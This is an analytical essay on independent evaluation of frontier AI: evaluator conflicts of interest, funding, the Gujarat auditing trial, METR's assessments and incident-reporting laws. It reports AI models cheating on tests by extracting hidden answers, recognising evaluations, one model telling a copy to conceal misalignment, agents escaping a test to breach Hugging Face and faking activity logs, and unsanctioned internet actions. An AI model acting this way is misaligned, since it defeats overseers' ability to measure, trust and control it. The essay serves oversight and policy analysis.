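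Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

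Even if a government paid Faculty's fee, a larger conflict of interest would remain, because Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has business tied to Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a dedicated practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty published a damaging finding about Claude, it could hurt a product that Accenture recommends to clients.

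Accenture does have reasons to be careful. It is a large firm with many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small laboratory might. It would also want to know about a fault in a model its own staff use, though it could deal with the fault privately. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When Anthropic announced the deal, the two sides were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

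METR, by contrast, says on its site (*Featured Research*) that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. Free tokens are a form of support, but less worrying than a fee, because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with them.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

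On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluation. More than 100 people had signed by then, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number later passed 200. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

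1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They have full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
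3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on after a critical report.
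5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where the company must protect other people's sensitive data.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because it has other business with Anthropic. The third condition allows redactions for intellectual property, the category that the companies and evaluators were already arguing about. The signatories want companies to use several evaluators but let the companies choose them.

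Some signatories, including the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, would benefit if companies met these conditions. This may help explain why the letter is firmer about developers' conduct than about how to choose among evaluators. It is not a reason to dismiss the conditions, most of which would also constrain the evaluators.

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which includes a checklist on matters such as who controlled the evaluation and whether staff had conflicts of interest. The Forum lists work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early examples of the standard's use. One of these, METR's Frontier Risk Report, let companies withdraw without public notice, so a report can apply the standard and still allow this. The letter's signatories acknowledge that their list is not comprehensive and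 say that such conditions need to be standardised and enforced.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He writes that many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. He makes a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

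Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of METR staff's potential conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that the charities and evaluators had grown up around their investors. Most people would probably trust such evaluators less, whatever the individuals' intentions.

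David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has made a related complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to AFP, METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy would rule out direct payments from the companies, but not donations from other people who hold shares in them.

Bak-Coleman shows that connections exist, but not that they changed a finding. It is also unclear which way they would bias findings. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring reports, while a donor who fears human extinction might prefer alarming ones. The connections are more likely to affect what evaluators choose to study. Evaluators with similar donors may all study loss of control and leave other harms to somebody else, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence than it looks.

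People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. After reading it, he wrote a second essay about its gaps, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman says this misses people who recently left a company, recently finished consulting for one, or have a job offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties, and PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

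Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR had told its readers about the talks. In his other example, a contributor to the Frontier Risk Report had left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, and the report's checklist did not mention this. The second example is the better argument for changing the standard, because readers could not have learned of the contributor's connection to OpenAI from the checklist.

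AEF-1 also prohibits the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but does not expressly prohibit the company's competitors from having such control. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not bar the work on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Medical guideline panels of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go beyond disclosure by letting members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

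His objection about future access is harder to answer. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he worries that a critical one would ruin his chances of a job at the company and another invitation. A longer cooling-off period would help with the job, but no checklist can remove the worry about the invitation as long as the company decides whom to invite. AEF-1 can make influence easier to see, but reducing this kind of influence would require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. The best evidence on that change comes from factories in western India.

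### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can disqualify firms that file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

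Before beginning the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

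The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system for two years and left the rest under the existing one.

| Feature | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
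| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on readings | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the more accurate auditors in the second year |

The engineers repeated the auditors' readings at the same places, without warning the plants. Near the end of the trial, they made the same checks at a sample of plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

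Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulate matter, but 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass.

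Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned to a plant for a fixed fee than when the plant had hired them. This is strong evidence that the difference comes from the terms of the work and not just from the honesty of particular firms.

The plants also cut their pollution in response, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They were also most at risk, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

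Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other, since repeat readings do little good if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and a generous fee won't help much if nobody checks the work.

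### How far the result carries over to AI

The paper cautions that its findings may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in ways that affect almost every part of the reform. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same gas with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no agreed legal limit to test against, and two competent teams may get different results because they gave a model different tools or instructions. A second team could still repeat a sample of the first team's tests, but only if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

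Random assignment also needs enough auditors to draw from. In Gujarat, 42 firms took part in the first year, and more volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers could use. But only a few organisations can study sabotage by a frontier model, and each has its own speciality, so a random draw could give a question about biological weapons to a team that works on software.

The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI, because many of the auditors there appear to have invented readings, and nothing comparable has come to light about the AI evaluators discussed here. The AI evaluators' reports are more likely to err by testing too narrowly, interpreting results generously or leaving out a detail, and a repeat test might not detect these errors.

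Before the trial by Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties for false reports, but false reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors. That should lower expectations of a voluntary standard such as AEF-1, which relies heavily on disclosure. Duflo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An embedded evaluator who shares an office with the company's staff is more exposed to this than one who visits three times a year. It is somewhat encouraging that better incentives in the trial changed auditors' behaviour despite their existing ties.

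Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. An evaluator's income would then not depend on any one client. But if a body run by the companies also chose the evaluators, the companies could still favour lenient ones as a group.

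Even with money from an independent fund, evaluators would still need access to the companies. The plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit by law, and the regulator could cut off the water and electricity of a plant that refused. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it still designed its pilot around the fact that companies were free to leave. A legal right to enter would probably make an evaluator in METR's position more independent than new funding would.

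## How reliable are evaluators' findings?

An evaluator with a legal right to enter, steady funding and no conflicts of interest could still get the wrong answer. Most errors in AI evaluation are honest mistakes that come from the tasks, the way the evaluator sets up the model, the scoring, or differences between a test and ordinary use.

Models soon solve nearly every task in a benchmark, and their scores then no longer separate them from better models. Researchers write a harder benchmark, but its scores are not comparable with those on the old one, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. If a test has only a few very hard tasks, some lucky or unlucky attempts can change the result a lot. METR's estimate of the length of task Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can handle had an upper limit of more than 20 hours of human work, about four times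 its central figure. METR thought this was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Evaluators can also fail at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model's performance depends on its harness (the software that gives it tools and instructions) and on how much computing power it can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public. The figure is rough, but an evaluator with a small budget will tend to underestimate what the same model can do for its developer.

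### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR times people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as the time a model can keep running.

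The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of completing it is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. On a curve that shallow, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 75% multiplies the horizon by about six, so a few results on long tasks can matter a great deal.

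Critics doubted the measure before GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. If those people were unusually slow, every model's horizon would be too long. This would distort comparisons between models less than the absolute figures, which people usually quote.

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. As far as METR could detect, Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests used to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected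 answer.

METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are a fair sample |
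| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Exploiting a flaw is as good as doing the work |

The lowest of the three figures would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven full working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Each way of treating the cheating attempts has a flaw. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. A figure above 270 hours is well beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to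 measure.

The 95% intervals cover only the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks and attempts, assuming the scoring rule is right. The other two rules both give estimates outside the standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have recorded a different amount of cheating from the same model.

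METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies less on METR's own test than a reader might assume. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of this review, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

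### Models that recognise a test

Sol's cheating was at least visible. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the evaluator gets a good result that does not hold outside the test. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, although METR does not report that Sol did this.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in Sol. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, so it could read some of this reasoning directly. The post gives no rate, and a rate would have been hard to interpret. Counting the passages where a model writes that it may be in a test would miss the cases where it noticed but didn't write so, and would include cases where it noticed but behaved no differently.

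METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. An incident that OpenAI shared, in which a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, makes this more plausible.

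The argument is reasonable, but it makes test results hard to use because it treats bad behaviour as somewhat reassuring. It also makes good behaviour somewhat suspicious, so an evaluator needs another way to tell whether a model is well behaved or is carefully hiding bad behaviour. METR says a traditional test before release cannot do this and that the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

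### Ten runs out of 122

A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often something happens, even when everyone agrees on what happened in each run. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that models had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (8.2%). The Wilson method, a standard formula for yes-or-no results in small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%, so the true rate under those test conditions could plausibly be half the reported one or nearly double it. To halve the width of the interval, UK AISI would have needed roughly four times as many runs.

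The calculation assumes that the runs were independent. If many of them used the same task, and that task tended to elicit the behavior being measured, the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent runs would, and the interval should be wider.

Even if there had been no unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar jobs would have about 240 incidents.

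None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its model Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in this testing. This was a cybersecurity test, and UK AISI was running the model without its cyber safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access. Most customers use a model with its safeguards on, and for other tasks. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026) reproduces a post by the journalist Eric Geller, who thought the findings were serious, especially the attempted poisoning of open-source software packages, but cautioned that the models were not set up as they would be in the real world.

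OpenAI's hundredfold drop with the production ChatGPT setup suggests how large the difference can be for customers. A developer's own agents may work with internet access and without such safeguards, which would be closer to the conditions of UK AISI's test.

### METR's check on Anthropic's account

Evaluators can also check what a developer has already told the public. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to look into the claim.

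The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, they also examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

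The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so one year at the later rate brings about as much progress as two years at the earlier rate.

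Access to unreleased models changed this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher, which METR attributes to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to thezvi, someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

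As with Sol, the interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

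METR had less evidence about what caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. 80,000 Hours reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other causes, so a cause it did not think of or could not see would weaken the argument.

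Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual speed differs from the speed of the whole company. METR has had trouble measuring productivity itself. In its early 2025 experiment, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) tried again and found some signs of a speedup, but it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It called the new data very weak evidence for the size of any increase.

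According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it found a doubling. That makes it less likely that the evaluators simply found what they were looking for.

### What Anthropic had told the public

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, compares the public August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

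In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

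Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but a poor guide to the company's position because it didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure Anthropic was. Readers without the private version could not have noticed what was missing.

In its review of the previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had made the plainer mistake of counting one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. In a later version of the review, which allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, METR raised no problem with how the company presented its evidence. METR had also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Its November assessment describes roughly that situation.

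### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

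Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

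Both reasons for the redactions are plausible, and both coincide with Anthropic's commercial interest. McCandlish's agreement with METR adds only a little support, because he and METR used the same internal records. It is also unclear which answer would have suited the company, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and news of rapid progress could attract investors as easily as alarm regulators.

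Some of METR's findings are more reliable than others. The benchmark estimate has a published range, and its weaknesses can be discussed openly. METR relied mostly on its own judgement for the 80% attributed to AI and for the finding that nothing would clearly hold back further progress in the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in the latter, and its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within METR's team. A second evaluator with the same access could test these judgements. Legislators could too, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

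### Evaluators' own lapses

Developers' fear of leaks has some basis in METR's record. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year, but said it believed the attackers got no sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app the researcher built with AI-written code. A flaw silently disabled the app's login, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

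METR did not notice because it often runs very large evaluations and is used to odd error messages. The developer had given it the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or companies' secrets, which limited the damage. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines and added spending alerts where it can.

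The May incident came closer to developers' confidential data. Hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, METR accidentally left the database behind its public transcript viewer open to queries. The database contained some data from sensitive models, which METR had included by mistake. METR took the service down after a tip about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher later reported. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

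These lapses make it easier for a developer to argue for redactions and narrow access, though they do not make METR's measurements wrong. METR has since hired a security lead and paid consultants to attack its systems. Other outside testers have made errors that affected third parties. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from a contractor's test environment, or while interacting with it, and broke into three organisations' systems. Evaluators who use AI agents to sort through records must also allow for the agents' mistakes.

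METR is the main source on its own security failures, much as developers are on theirs. Its security consultants validated its findings on the March theft, but METR had hired them. METR also showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

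## What must be reported to regulators, and what reaches the public?

METR voluntarily published its security lapses. AI developers are legally required to report some of theirs, but the requirement covers few kinds of event, and the public usually has no right to see the reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for providers to comply.

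| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers above the same threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": three kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth is dangerous deception of the developer | The same four kinds | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment |
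| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Recipient | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
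| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What is published | A yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information, from 2027 | Annual reports from 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports |

The California terms come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, borrows some of California's key definitions. A law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's terms. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives New York's penalties, and the page *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the state's 24-hour rule and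 annual reports.

California's $1 million fine means little to a company that has raised tens of billions. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's penalty also applies only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to report.

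A California report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. New York's form has the same four items, according to IRMI, which publishes on risk and insurance. Developers that sign the European code commit to reporting much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. They also commit to updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Only the European format gives a regulator much chance of telling whether an incident came from one badly built test environment or from a wider problem.

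### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. Later that month, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the known facts with state law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the analysis applies to all three.

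The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk that materializes must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The breach caused no harm on this scale. Hugging Face said the intruder accessed five datasets and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

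The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research have since reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That makes the deception condition much easier to meet.

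SB 53's exception for evaluations probably does not apply to the OpenAI incident. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited damage and seems far from causing mass injury. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The condition also concerns how much risk an incident reveals, so an attack that did little damage could still meet it. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it was in July, but a reasonable official could still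 decide that no report is required.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not identify the condition the breach failed to meet.

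New York's law was not in force in July. Its new office will have the power to make rules, so it may be able to settle some of these doubts. California's Office of Emergency Services has much less authority. SB 53 lets it adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules, but gives it no general power to redefine an incident. A yearly review by California's Department of Technology, due by January 2027, must consider the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but SB 53 does not require it to consider the definition of a critical safety incident.

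In the EU, the breach would qualify under the Act's definition only if the damage to Hugging Face amounted to serious harm to property, which seems doubtful on the known facts. The code of practice fits the breach better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. It is debatable whether this wording extends the Act's definition or only sets a deadline for breaches that already meet it.

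Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. OpenAI has said that the main model in the breach was an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the exclusion would not cover it if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU. This is an interpretation of the text, and the European AI Office would have to decide.

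Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that these triggers require knowledge that usually comes from a report. An official often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event reveals a higher risk, without seeing the details. They would make developers report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose failures of safety and security. The July breach would have qualified on all three grounds. Their approach would produce more reports of minor events, which is a real drawback, but a small one if the first report is only a few lines long.

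OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) but now wants a stronger law. In August, the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Who hires the auditor?

SB 53 does not require audits. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also state to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though it would be lawful to report that none were.

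ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but its description of the law is fair.

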